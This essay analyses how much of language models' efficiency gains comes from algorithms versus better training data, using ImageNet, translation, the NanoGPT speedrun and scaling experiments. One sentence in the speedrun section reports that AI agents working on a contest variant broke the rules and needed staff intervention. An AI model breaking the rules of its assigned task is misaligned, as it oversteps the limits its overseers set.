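| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | perplexity | about 3 | 1.5 to 64 (90%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | 38 benchmarks on one scale | 6 | 1 to 50 (across families) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, regression on date and compute | 38 benchmarks on one scale | 20 | 7 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct comparison of models | 38 benchmarks on one scale | 10 (median) | 2 to 400 (across capability levels) |
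| Scher, median | average of ten benchmarks | 16 | 2 to 30,000 (across scores) |
| Scher, overall guess | mixed evidence | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | length of tasks | 3 | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Anson Ho at Epoch AI, best guess | mixed evidence | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The ranges are too wide to show that progress is faster on tests of skill than in perplexity, and Whitfill and colleagues' rate is no faster. The estimates also cover different periods and stages of training. Most of the later ones concern models from 2023 onwards and include some of the benefit of post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main training run. Ho and colleagues deliberately left post-training out in 2024. Post-training can matter a great deal, since Anson Ho credits the first reasoning models in his survey with a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics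 tests.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates algorithmic progress at about 3-fold a year, but for the cost of running models instead of training them. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, and the 3-fold figure is what remains after adjusting for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes lists this result beside the eight-month estimate and a guess of about 4-fold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The three numbers are close, but they aren't evidence for one another, because a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train.

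### Why tests of skill reward chosen text

Perplexity is calculated from the average loss over every token of a text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose 1% of the test text is mathematics, and a developer adds exercises that halve the model's loss on that part. If the loss was 3 on both the mathematics and the rest of the text, the average falls by 0.5%, to 2.985, and perplexity falls by 1.5%. If perplexity usually falls by 10% a year, that is less than two months of progress. The same exercises could raise the model's score on a mathematics exam from poor to good.

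Developers can also choose training text to raise a model's exam scores. Text full of worked problems would not help the model predict Wikipedia, and may even make it slightly worse at that. A developer who switched to such text would then seem to have made fast algorithmic progress when measured by exam scores, but none when measured by Wikipedia prediction.

Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to particular benchmarks. They compared recent benchmarks on which large developers report results with recent ones on which they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, but the difference was not statistically significant. It is much smaller than the 0.55 units that the best models gain each year, but with k at 0.168, it is equivalent to doubling the compute. If the advantage had built up over two years, it would explain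 about a fifth of the measured log rate.

The test would also miss most of the effect, because text that teaches mathematics in general improves scores on every mathematics benchmark, whether or not the developer reports them. Readers of Scher's analysis raised related concerns that later models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks and that benchmark questions leak into training text over time. Scher accepted both as important limitations.

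### The teacher's compute

Distillation means training a small model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. Using synthetic data is often similar, since it involves training models on text that a stronger model generated. In both cases, analysts usually count only the compute used to train the student.

Ignoring the compute used to train the teacher can make a distilled model look much more efficient. Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a student that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, Google's BERT, and took 3% of the compute to train. Counting only the student's compute gives a 33-fold saving. But training both models took 103% of BERT's compute, so training DistilBERT saved compute only because BERT already existed. If ten students shared the teacher's compute equally, each would account for 13%, and the saving would be about 8-fold. There is no obviously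 right way to divide the teacher's compute, because a teacher is usually useful for other things.

Teacher models mainly help others catch up. Once one developer has reached a capability, its model can produce training text that lets smaller models reach the same capability with less compute. Scher gives this as one reason the catch-up rate may exceed the rate at which algorithms improve at the frontier. Epoch AI's Anson Ho points out that if the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce its capabilities but doesn't provide greater capabilities for the same 10²⁵ FLOP.

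Distillation should not affect the eight-month rate much, because Ho and colleagues excluded student models from their 2024 study. Ho, Denain and colleagues also removed the student models they could identify from their main analysis. When they put those models back, two of the three estimates based on Llama families stayed at 5 and 20, and the third fell from 4 to 3. Known distillation thus doesn't seem to explain the fast rates. But developers often don't say whether they used a teacher, and many recent models trained on unknown amounts of synthetic text, so some uncounted compute surely remains in both versions of the analysis.

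Anson Ho nevertheless considers distillation and synthetic data the strongest part of Millidge's case, and thinks that "the bulk" of the efficiency gains comes from better data. Another reason to think so is that models became more capable over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent gains do. But new algorithms would explain it just as well, and none of the estimates in the table separates the two.

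## What data share does the comparison of rates imply?

Comparing the eight-month halving time for language models with the 16-month one for ImageNet suggests that better data produced half of the language-model gains. This share falls to 11% with the other ImageNet rate and rises to 71% with a faster language-model rate. These estimates hold only if algorithms improved equally fast in both fields. The best evidence against that assumption comes from machine translation, a language task whose training text hardly changed.

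### The subtraction

The log rate for language models is the sum of a part due to algorithms and a part due to data. On ImageNet, if the training data really stayed the same, only algorithms contribute:

language log rate = A(language) + D

ImageNet log rate = A(ImageNet)

If A is the same in both fields, subtracting the second line from the first leaves D. Dividing D by the language log rate gives

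data share = 1 − (ImageNet log rate / language log rate)

A log rate is 8.32 divided by the halving time in months (8.32 is 12 × ln 2), so the same formula in halving times is

data share = 1 − (language halving time / ImageNet halving time)

With 8 and 16 months, the log rates are 1.04 and 0.52, and the data share is 50%.

If algorithms improved at different speeds, the formula gives the wrong share. The true share is 1 − A(language) / language log rate, and the formula puts A(ImageNet) in place of A(language). The difference between the estimate and the truth is therefore

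error = (A(language) − A(ImageNet)) / language log rate

Suppose that algorithms alone halved the compute needed for language models every 12 months, compared with every 16 months on ImageNet. The two values of A are then 0.69 and 0.52. Dividing the difference of 0.17 by the overall log rate for language models, 1.04, gives an error of 17 percentage points, so the formula gives a data share of 50% when the true share is 33%. The same difference produces a smaller error if language models improved faster overall. At 6-fold a year, where the log rate is 1.79, the error is 10 points.

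D is a remainder, so it also includes any interaction between new algorithms and new data. In estimates from tests of skill, it also includes some of the benefit of post-training and of uncounted teacher compute. These additions usually make the data share look larger than it is.

### From 11% to 77%

None of the studies behind these rates reports a data share. The table applies the formula to their central estimates.

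| Language-model rate | Halving time (months) | Data share with ImageNet at 16 months | Data share with ImageNet at 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, 2012 to 2023 | 8 | 50% | 11% |
| 38 benchmarks, most capable models: 6-fold a year | 4.6 | 71% | 48% |
| 38 benchmarks, most efficient models: 9-fold a year | 3.8 | 76% | 58% |
| Anson Ho's best guess: 10-fold a year | 3.6 | 77% | 60% |

The 9-fold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues, who also tracked the models that performed best for their compute, whether or not those models were the most capable of their time. Their estimates for these models range from 3-fold to 40-fold.

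The choice of ImageNet rate matters about as much as the choice of language-model rate, and neither ImageNet rate is ideal. The 9-month rate comes from a method similar to the one used for language models, since Ho and colleagues adapted Erdil and Besiroglu's approach to text. But the sample behind it includes models trained on extra data. For each tenth of the 9-month log rate that came from better pictures, the 11% in the table should rise by about 9 points. The 16-month rate has a cleaner training set, but Hernandez and Brown measured it by retraining old networks to a fixed score, and nobody has measured language models that way over the same years. The 50% may therefore partly reflect a difference in method.

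The uncertainty in each rate makes the range much wider. The conference version of the language study gives an interval of 2 to 22 months, and the ImageNet fit gives 4 to 25. Pairing 2 months with 25 gives a data share of 92%, and pairing 22 with 4 gives −450%. A negative share would mean that the training text got worse or, more plausibly, that algorithms improved faster for language than for images.

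These extremes are not a confidence interval, because both studies would have to be badly wrong in opposite directions. If the two errors are independent and each halving time follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the preprint's interval for language models (4.5 to 14.3 months) and the one for ImageNet give a rough interval for the data share of −180% to 70%. Hernandez and Brown published no interval for their estimate of 16 months. If that estimate were exact, the preprint's rounded range of 5 to 14 months would imply a share between 13% and 69%.

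Ho and colleagues point out that their rate for language models lies within the interval for computer vision. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho also treats agreement with computer vision as a reason to believe that progress in language models is several-fold a year. But the intervals are so wide that the two rates would agree even if data had produced half of the progress in language models, so their agreement doesn't show that the data share is small.

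### Translation improved much faster than ImageNet

Hernandez and Brown measured progress on a few tasks besides image classification. Their translation results use WMT-14, a collection of English sentences with French translations from a 2014 research workshop. Researchers score systems on it with BLEU, which measures how closely the word sequences in a system's output match those in a human translation.

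| Older system | Newer system | Task | Reduction in compute | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | Transformer | English to French | 61-fold | 3 years | 6 months |
| GNMT | Transformer | English to French | 9-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | Go | 8-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five Rerun | Dota 2 (a video game) | 5-fold | 2 months | 25 days |

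*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) describes Seq2Seq, a recurrent network trained to translate English into French. Hernandez and Brown put its training compute at 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer. The smaller of two Transformers used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP over its full training run and, according to its creators, matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through. Matching Seq2Seq therefore took about 61 times less compute, since 4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61.

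If we use translation instead of ImageNet as the control, the eight-month rate implies a data share of 1 − 8/6, or −33%, in the comparison with Seq2Seq, and −100% in the comparison with GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system. A negative share would mean that algorithms explain more than all of the progress in language models. A rate of 6-fold a year implies a data share of 23% in the Seq2Seq comparison, but the share in the GNMT comparison is still negative.

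Translation is in some ways a better control than ImageNet because it is a language task, and the Transformer's success at it carried over to language models. But it is useful as a control only if the systems being compared were trained on the same text.

### Did the translation systems learn from the same sentences?

Seq2Seq and the Transformer were trained on different versions of the same translation dataset. Sutskever and colleagues trained Seq2Seq on 12 million sentence pairs, which they describe as a clean, selected subset, while Vaswani and colleagues trained the Transformer on the full 36 million. Both versions stayed in use under the same name. For example, *Simplifying Neural Machine Translation with Addition-Subtraction Twin-Gated Recurrent Networks* (2018) still follows earlier work in using 12 million of the 36 million pairs.

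The Transformer's larger number of sentence pairs should favour it, but Seq2Seq's smaller set was probably better per pair. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) describes what seems to be the same subset, with 348 million French words out of 850 million. The paper describes the text collected from the web as quite noisy and reports using news translations from earlier years to select the most relevant material. The test also consisted of news, so Seq2Seq was trained on text chosen to suit the test.

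The Transformer also had little time to benefit from the larger set. It matched Seq2Seq after about 20,000 training steps, each with roughly 25,000 English tokens. At 25 words per sentence, the average in the smaller set, that makes at most 20 million sentences, or just over half a pass through the data. A single Seq2Seq network went through its 12 million pairs seven and a half times, or 90 million in total. So the Transformer had trained on at most 1.7 times as many different sentences as Seq2Seq, and on each of them about once, which could hardly explain a 61-fold saving.

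Results with recurrent networks also suggest that the extra sentences weren't essential. One of these networks in the 2018 study scored 38.6 BLEU after training on the 12 million pairs, slightly more than the 38.1 the smaller Transformer scored after training on all 36 million.

The comparison with GNMT avoids most of this problem. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports a training set of 36 million pairs, the same number used for the Transformer. Vaswani and colleagues give compute figures for both systems, 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP for GNMT and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ for the larger Transformer, which matched GNMT 68% of the way through its training. The resulting 9-fold saving in compute seems to come from algorithms alone.

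### Is the 61-fold saving too large?

The 61-fold figure compares one Transformer with five Seq2Seq networks. Hernandez and Brown put Seq2Seq's training compute at 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They cite OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which leaves out ensembles and estimates 7.3 × 10¹⁸ or 8.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, depending on the method. Hernandez and Brown's figure is about five times the higher estimate, which makes sense because Sutskever and colleagues combined five networks to reach their best score of 34.8 BLEU, compared with 30.6 for a single network.

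Combining several copies of a network takes a lot of compute for the gain in score. A single Seq2Seq network used about 11 times as much compute as the Transformer needed to match all five combined. The Transformer must have passed the single network's lower score even sooner, so the compute saving at that level is at least 11-fold, and the halving time is at most about 10 months. With a 10-month halving time as the control, the eight-month rate implies a data share of 20% instead of −33%. The true share for a single network is probably between the two, but a more precise estimate would require the Transformer's scores from early in training.

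Another problem with the compute figures makes the saving look too small. The Transformer was trained on eight NVIDIA P100 chips for 12 hours. To reach its published total of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, each chip would have had to perform 9.5 trillion operations a second. This is about the P100's rated peak, and real training runs are slower. When OpenAI estimated Seq2Seq's compute from its training time, it assumed that the chips ran at a third of their peak. The Transformer may therefore have needed much less compute than its published total.

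The most serious objection is that both translation results end with the same invention. If you measure a field from shortly before its greatest advance until that advance, you get a very high rate, whatever happens afterwards. A 61-fold saving is just under six halvings, which would take almost eight years at ImageNet's pace, so translation algorithms could have stopped improving in 2017 and still matched ImageNet's average pace from 2014 to mid-2022.

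Estimates of how much the Transformer contributed to language models differ widely. Ho and colleagues estimate a saving of about 7-fold, with an interval of 3 to 46, and count it as roughly a fifth of all algorithmic progress over nine years on a logarithmic scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates a saving of about 77-fold over an older recurrent design at 2017 compute levels, and finds that the saving grows with scale. That estimate makes a 61-fold saving in translation quite believable.

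### Games and older kinds of software

The results for Go and Dota 2 are weaker evidence. Hernandez and Brown warn that they cover short periods and mostly reflect the work of single research groups. For Go, they multiplied a 4.4-fold drop in total compute by 700,000/390,000, because AlphaZero matched its predecessor after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps. Part of the reduction in compute for Dota 2 came from a more stable task. The original system trained for ten months while the game's makers changed the rules about every two weeks, but the rerun trained only on the final version.

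Neither game has a fixed training set. These programs learn by playing against themselves, so a better algorithm plays better games and then learns from them. Some of the measured saving may come from better training data, even though no person collected or selected that data.

The pace of algorithmic progress can vary widely in other areas of computing. Ho and colleagues cite a study of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. It found that the amount of experience needed to reach a target score halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task and the score. Used as controls for the eight-month rate, these two figures would give data shares of −60% and 56%. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a survey of algorithms for many kinds of computing problem, which found that about half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all.

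The pace can also change within one field. Mixed-integer programming finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers. In one benchmark cited by Hernandez and Brown, the software for this doubled in speed every 13 months over 21 years, though the head of a company that sells such software ran the analysis. Another study, cited by Ho and colleagues, compared programs from about 2001 with those of 2020 and found a 50-fold gain from algorithms, or a doubling about every 40 months. Some of the difference may come from the choice of problems, but a rate from one period can still be a poor guide to another.

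### Five differences between images and text

The periods differ most for the faster language-model rates. The 16-month ImageNet rate ends in 2019, while most of the models behind the 6-fold rate date from 2023 or later. If algorithms improved faster in those years than on ImageNet in the 2010s, the formula overstates data's share. Millidge instead believes that core training methods stayed essentially the same from 2022 to 2024 while developers improved their data. In that case, 71% is too low. When Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace in their own sample, progress seemed much faster after the start of 2017 than before, but the difference was small for every other dividing year they tried.

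The comparison probably overstates data's share because its targets differ in difficulty. Hernandez and Brown mainly measured progress toward AlexNet's accuracy, which later networks passed easily, while the newer language-model estimates follow the most capable models. Erdil and Besiroglu's fit gives faster progress for harder targets, with a halving time of 5.4 months at 84% accuracy on ImageNet. If that were the control, the comparison would attribute none of the progress in language models to data, because their halving time is longer, at eight months.

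Reusing the same images biases the estimate of data's share in both directions. Much of the saving on ImageNet came from cutting repeat passes over the images, and language models make few such passes. If this made progress easier on ImageNet, the formula understates data's share. The effect may be limited, because an algorithm that learns faster can also need fewer tokens of new text. A small, fixed set of images also makes methods that need more data look less valuable, as it did at first with the Vision Transformer, so ImageNet's rate is too low and data's share too high.

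Research effort has probably favoured language, at least since the late 2010s. More people working on language-model algorithms should have made those algorithms improve faster, and under the formula the extra progress would count as a contribution from data. But progress rarely rises in proportion to effort. Hernandez and Brown cite a finding that doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also report that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, but those figures don't show how researchers divided their time between images and text.

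The image networks and language models were trained with very different amounts of compute. By Erdil and Besiroglu's count, AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. The largest Llama 2 model took about 8.4 × 10²³, or 1.8 million times as much. If new algorithms save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, language models gained more from them than small image networks could. The formula would then overstate data's contribution, perhaps by a lot.

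Most of these differences make the data share look too large, but some matter more than others. If language-model algorithms really stopped improving in the early 2020s, that alone could outweigh the other differences for recent models.

### The case for making the comparison anyway

The comparison's main advantage is that it doesn't require private training data. Developers rarely publish their text collections, so outsiders can't retrain old and new language models on the original text. ImageNet's pictures and many of the programs used to train models on them are public, so anyone can check the measurements.

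The two fields also share many inventions, which is some reason to expect similar rates. Hernandez and Brown credit most of the progress on ImageNet to techniques that don't depend much on the task, such as residual connections and normalisation. The Transformer uses both in every layer, and its designers took residual connections from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown suspect that tasks with heavy investment and obvious progress improve at similar rates, though they are less confident that this holds across images, language and games.

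The formula can also test a claim about data by working backwards. If data has a share s of the progress, algorithms alone must have a halving time of

language halving time / (1 − s)

For data to account for 90% of the eight-month rate, algorithms alone would have to take 80 months to halve the compute needed, five times as long as on ImageNet. At that pace, a 61-fold saving would take about 40 years, and even the cautious 11-fold saving over a single Seq2Seq network would take 23 years. It is hard to believe that algorithms improved so slowly over a period that includes the Transformer, though a 90% share is more plausible for the years after 2017.

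For the data share to be 50%, algorithms would have to halve the compute needed every 16 months, a 1.7-fold reduction per year. Gundlach estimates almost the same rate for language models, about 1.6-fold per year with data and model size held fixed.

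## How fast do language models improve when the text is fixed?

Comparing language models with ImageNet requires assuming that text and image algorithms improved equally fast. Experiments that train every language model on the same text avoid this assumption. In the best-documented one, a public contest, the compute needed to reach the same performance has fallen about 1.6-fold a year by one estimate, nearly ImageNet's pace. But these experiments use small models, and some inventions save far more compute in large training runs. So the gap between a fixed-text rate and the overall rate for language models does not measure the effect of better data alone.

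### A race to a loss of 3.28

Keller Jordan, who also wrote CIFAR-10 Airbench, founded the NanoGPT speedrun in 2024. Entrants train a small language model as quickly as they can on eight NVIDIA H100 chips, using text from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages. The model must reach an average loss of 3.28, or a perplexity of about 27, on pages held back for testing. This target is the loss that Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 reached after 45 minutes.

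The rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), the contest's code and list of records, let entrants change almost anything except the sequence of tokens in the training and validation text. Entrants must also repeat their runs often enough to show that the average loss meets the target. Fixing the tokens is stricter than fixing the text, because it also rules out changing the tokeniser. In January 2025, when the record was 2.99 minutes, one entrant finished in 2.77 by splitting the same text into tokens more efficiently. The run didn't count, although most people would call a better tokeniser an algorithmic gain.

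| Date | Time | Speedup over the baseline | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 | Karpathy's baseline |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | 1.8 | Muon, a new optimiser |
| November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | 8.9 | a faster way to handle long stretches of text |
| January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | 15 | several changes to attention and the optimiser |
| October 2025 | 2.35 minutes | 19 | NorMuon, a variant of Muon |
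| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | 33 | a small correction to attention |
| by October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 68 | a large bundle, including a table of short word sequences |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 403 | hints from a lookup table |

The last record hardly belongs in a list of fixed-text results, because it uses 37 billion tokens of the same kind of text, nearly four times as many as the baseline was trained on. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) uses the machine's idle processors to build a lookup table of the tokens that followed each short sequence in that text. The model receives the most common ones as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The validation text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and the Book of Revelation that appear only a few times in the 37 billion tokens. On such passages, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, and the record model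 has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19. Most of the gain, though, came from stock phrases and other ordinary text. Because of the extra text, the contest works as a control for data only up to the 39.9-second record.

### Less of the same text

The baseline trained on 10 billion tokens, and the October 2025 version needed 0.73 billion, 14 times fewer. Training time fell 19-fold over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, 89% of the speedup came from reading less text, and the rest came from processing each token faster. Similarly, 82% of EfficientNet's gain on ImageNet came from making fewer passes over the images.

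The speedrun also settles something that ImageNet left open, which is whether newer methods can manage with fewer examples and not just fewer passes. The speedrun's newer recipes did, since the October 2025 code downloads only the first 900 million tokens of the collection. Anson Ho treats the "data-augmenting" pattern of progress in language models as weak evidence that the data got better. Here the same pattern appeared although nobody improved the data, so it is weaker evidence still. (The contest's design exaggerates the pattern a little. Entrants started from a model of 124 million parameters that was already small, so they had more room to save on tokens than on model size.)

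### Is it 1.6-fold a year or 5-fold?

When Gundlach analysed the speedrun in 2026, the total speedup was about 30-fold. Gundlach had AI models estimate the tokens and operations behind each record, and concluded that nearly all of the speedup came from needing fewer operations, with better use of the chips adding only about 1.1-fold. Training time is therefore a fair proxy for training compute, at least for the speedrun records up to early 2026.

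Gundlach counts the 30-fold gain as seven years of progress because the baseline is modeled on GPT-2, which dates from 2019. That is about 1.6-fold a year. The contest produced the gain in less than two years, which would make the annual factor more than 5.

The longer period makes sense for the early records because many of them used techniques that researchers had published years before, such as rotary embeddings, which encode each word's position. The entrants were applying in a few months what the field had learned since GPT-2, so it would be wrong to credit all of that progress to 2024. The longer period makes less sense for Muon and other techniques that entrants developed during the contest. It also assumes that Karpathy's baseline contained nothing newer than 2019.

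The pace after the catching-up period offers a rough check. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025, and many of the later improvements had not appeared outside the contest. Between January 2025 and May 2026 the time fell 2.2-fold, or about 1.8-fold a year. It then halved within five months, even excluding Brunborg's entry. Averaged over Gundlach's seven years, the improvement is 1.8-fold a year with the 39.9-second record, instead of 1.6-fold, and 2.4-fold a year with the 6.7-second record.

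A rate per calendar year also depends on how much work goes into the contest. Volunteers set most of the records, but AI agents have begun to contribute. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had Codex and Claude agents work on a version of the contest scored by training steps. Its staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the work, but also when the agents broke the rules or fixated on a single method.

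### How seriously to take the match with ImageNet

Gundlach's rate for the speedrun is 1.6, and Hernandez and Brown's for ImageNet is 1.68. The two measurements are very similar in some respects. Both measure how much compute newer methods need to reach an old model's final score. They are also fairly close in scale. By the 6ND formula, the speedrun's baseline used 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 16 to 28 times as much as AlexNet, whereas the largest Llama 2 model used well over a million times as much as AlexNet.

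Even so, the match may be a coincidence. It depends on the choice of seven years, and it weakens with every new record. The ImageNet measurement also ends in 2019, when the speedrun's nominally begins. The speedrun excludes the invention of the transformer because its baseline is already a transformer, while the ImageNet figure includes several of the biggest advances in image recognition.

Gundlach points to another case in which similar yearly rates hide a disagreement. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply a gain of about 1.58-fold a year between 2012 and 2023 for models of around 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is similar to the speedrun's average rate. But much of that gain comes from the move to transformers before 2019. For 2019 to 2023, the years that both analyses cover, the experiments predict a total gain of 2.85-fold, while the speedrun's average rate implies 6.77-fold. Gundlach suspects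 that some speedrun tricks don't carry over to larger models, that entrants have over-fitted the contest, and that the experiments missed some inventions.

### Tuned to one race

The winning recipe is now closely tuned to the contest. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), an account by one of the three Yale students who set the 81.2-second record, describes about two dozen approaches, most of which made things worse. The successful one let the students cut the run from 1,440 scheduled steps to 1,410. Without it, the shorter run missed the target by 0.003.

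Some methods failed mainly because of how the race is set up. Several newer optimisers keep a slowly changing average of past updates, which needs more than 1,500 steps to become useful, and the race ends before then. AdEMAMix, for example, averages over tens of thousands of steps. The students suspect that such methods could win with a bigger model and a longer run. New learning-rate schedules failed because earlier entrants had already tuned the final 200 steps by hand. A contest like this can therefore reject ideas that would help a large developer and reward ones that wouldn't.

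Most of the gain has carried over to somewhat larger models, though Jordan and colleagues concede that some of the methods probably won't scale. When they applied the October 2024 recipe to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. The run cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. That is a 2.5-fold saving, compared with 3.4- to 3.8-fold for the small model at the time. The contest also has a track for a model of about 350 million parameters, where the first record, set in January 2025, simply enlarged the small model's recipe. It cut the baseline's 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, a 12-fold speedup, compared with 15-fold for the small model by then.

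The optimiser Muon has spread furthest. Jordan and colleagues worked out many of its details in speed contests on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. They say that language models trained with Muon learn about 1.5 times as much from each token as those trained with the usual optimiser, and the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. So at least one improvement found with a fixed set of images also helped language models, and using ImageNet as a control depends on such transfer being common.

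### Why small experiments explain so little of 22,000

A more direct way to measure algorithms on fixed text is to replace parts of a modern training recipe with older versions. Gundlach and colleagues did this to look for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' rate implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models on web text, changing one component at a time and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

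The changes tested accounted for very little of the gain. Most single changes saved less than a factor of 2, including new activation functions, new ways of encoding word positions, better normalisation and better optimisers. The learning-rate schedule made almost no difference, although it had mattered a good deal on ImageNet.

The benefits of the changes also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from replacing an LSTM (the standard recurrent network before 2017) with a transformer, gives a predicted gain of 21.7-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues made all the changes together, they measured a gain of 7.9-fold. Estimates that multiply the published benefits of many inventions will tend to be too high for the same reason.

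They then added published estimates for changes they hadn't tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 1.6 for better tokenisers and 3 for better datasets. Together with the changes they had tested, these bring the total to 76-fold. With the text fixed, the factor of 3 for better datasets drops out, leaving about 25-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute the missing factor of several hundred to model size rather than to data, because small models don't show the full gain.

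### Savings that grow with the training run

Scale-dependent gains can arise when two algorithms improve at different speeds as compute grows. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a·C^(−α) for an old algorithm and as b·C^(−β) for a new one, where C is compute. Setting the two losses equal gives the factor by which the new algorithm cuts the old one's compute:

saving = k × C^(1 − α/β)

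If α and β are equal, the power of C is zero and the saving is k at every scale. If β is larger, the saving grows with compute. With α = 0.06 and β = 0.09, for example, it grows as the cube root of compute, so a training run with a thousand times more compute has a saving ten times as large.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the compute advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew as the target loss fell. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, which takes a transformer about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. They found no such growth when they compared a modern transformer with one that had most of its post-2017 improvements removed, or the Adam optimiser with an older one.

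The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between parameters and text. The influential Kaplan scaling laws of 2020 favoured training large models on relatively little text, but the Chinchilla study of 2022 showed that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. Following the older advice wastes little compute in small runs and more in large ones.

Extending both trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate for a leading model in 2023, gives a 352-fold saving from the transformer and a 3.7-fold saving from the Chinchilla correction. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6, which brings the total to about 3,360-fold. So how much of the 22,000-fold gain remains unexplained depends on the model's size. In the table, the figure for 10¹⁸ FLOP is Gundlach's interpolation, and the last column compares natural logarithms.

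| Training compute | Gain from algorithms, 2012 to 2023 | Share of the 22,000-fold gain left over |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 20-fold | 70% |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 155-fold | 50% |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3,360-fold | 19% |

If an analyst subtracted the rate for small models on fixed text from the overall rate, as one might do with ImageNet, the data share would be 50% at 10¹⁸ FLOP. More than half of that share comes from the growing advantage of transformers and of better-proportioned models. The remaining 19% is a factor of 6.5, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest several sources for it besides better data, including tokenisers, many small inventions and errors in their own exponents. They also cite Parker Whitfill's argument that the 22,000-fold figure may be about ten times too high. If it is, algorithms explain all of the gain, leaving none to attribute to data.

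The same effect can make progress appear where there is none. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, if developers only trained ever larger transformers of an unchanged design, the transformers' advantage over LSTMs would grow by about 63% a year, and anyone who modeled the improvement as a function of date would count it as algorithmic progress. The same models would show no progress when measured against an ordinary transformer.

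### How far can the trend be stretched?

The 352-fold saving is extrapolated from much smaller models. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, training it would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the trend has to hold over a further 100,000-fold increase in compute. Over that range, a small error in either exponent would greatly change the estimated saving.

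Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage at 77-fold for 2017. Sanderson and colleagues, whom they cite, put it at 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the lower figures are right, the trend may be less steep, and more of the 22,000 would be left for data and other causes to explain.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues deliberately used a plain design from before the transformer, and recurrent networks have improved since then. In 2024, BlinkDL trained a recurrent network called RWKV-7 on the speedrun's task in *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*. It got below the target loss after 3,200 steps, about as many as the best transformer of the time, though each step took longer. This doesn't show that an LSTM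 could match a transformer, but it suggests that part of the transformer's apparent advantage came from the general improvement of training methods after 2017.

Scale-dependent gains are also a poor explanation for the fastest recent rates. Ho, Denain and colleagues measured a 6-fold yearly gain mostly from models released since 2023. Nearly all of these are transformers whose developers already knew the Chinchilla result. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with scale, but it doesn't affect a comparison between two transformers. Unless newer inventions also save more compute in larger runs, which few people have tested, a gap between the recent rates and the fixed-text ones has to come from something else. Better data and post-training are the obvious candidates.

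### Small text and plenty of compute

Some contests fix a small amount of text and allow a lot of compute, the reverse of the speedrun. In NanoGPT Slowrun, the entry with the lowest validation loss wins. It has tracks with limits of 15 minutes, one hour and two hours on eight H100s, and another with no limit. One hour provides about 100 times the compute used by a baseline that goes through the text once. BabyLM, a yearly contest that began in 2023, allows at most 100 million words of training text, though later rounds have let entrants choose the text.

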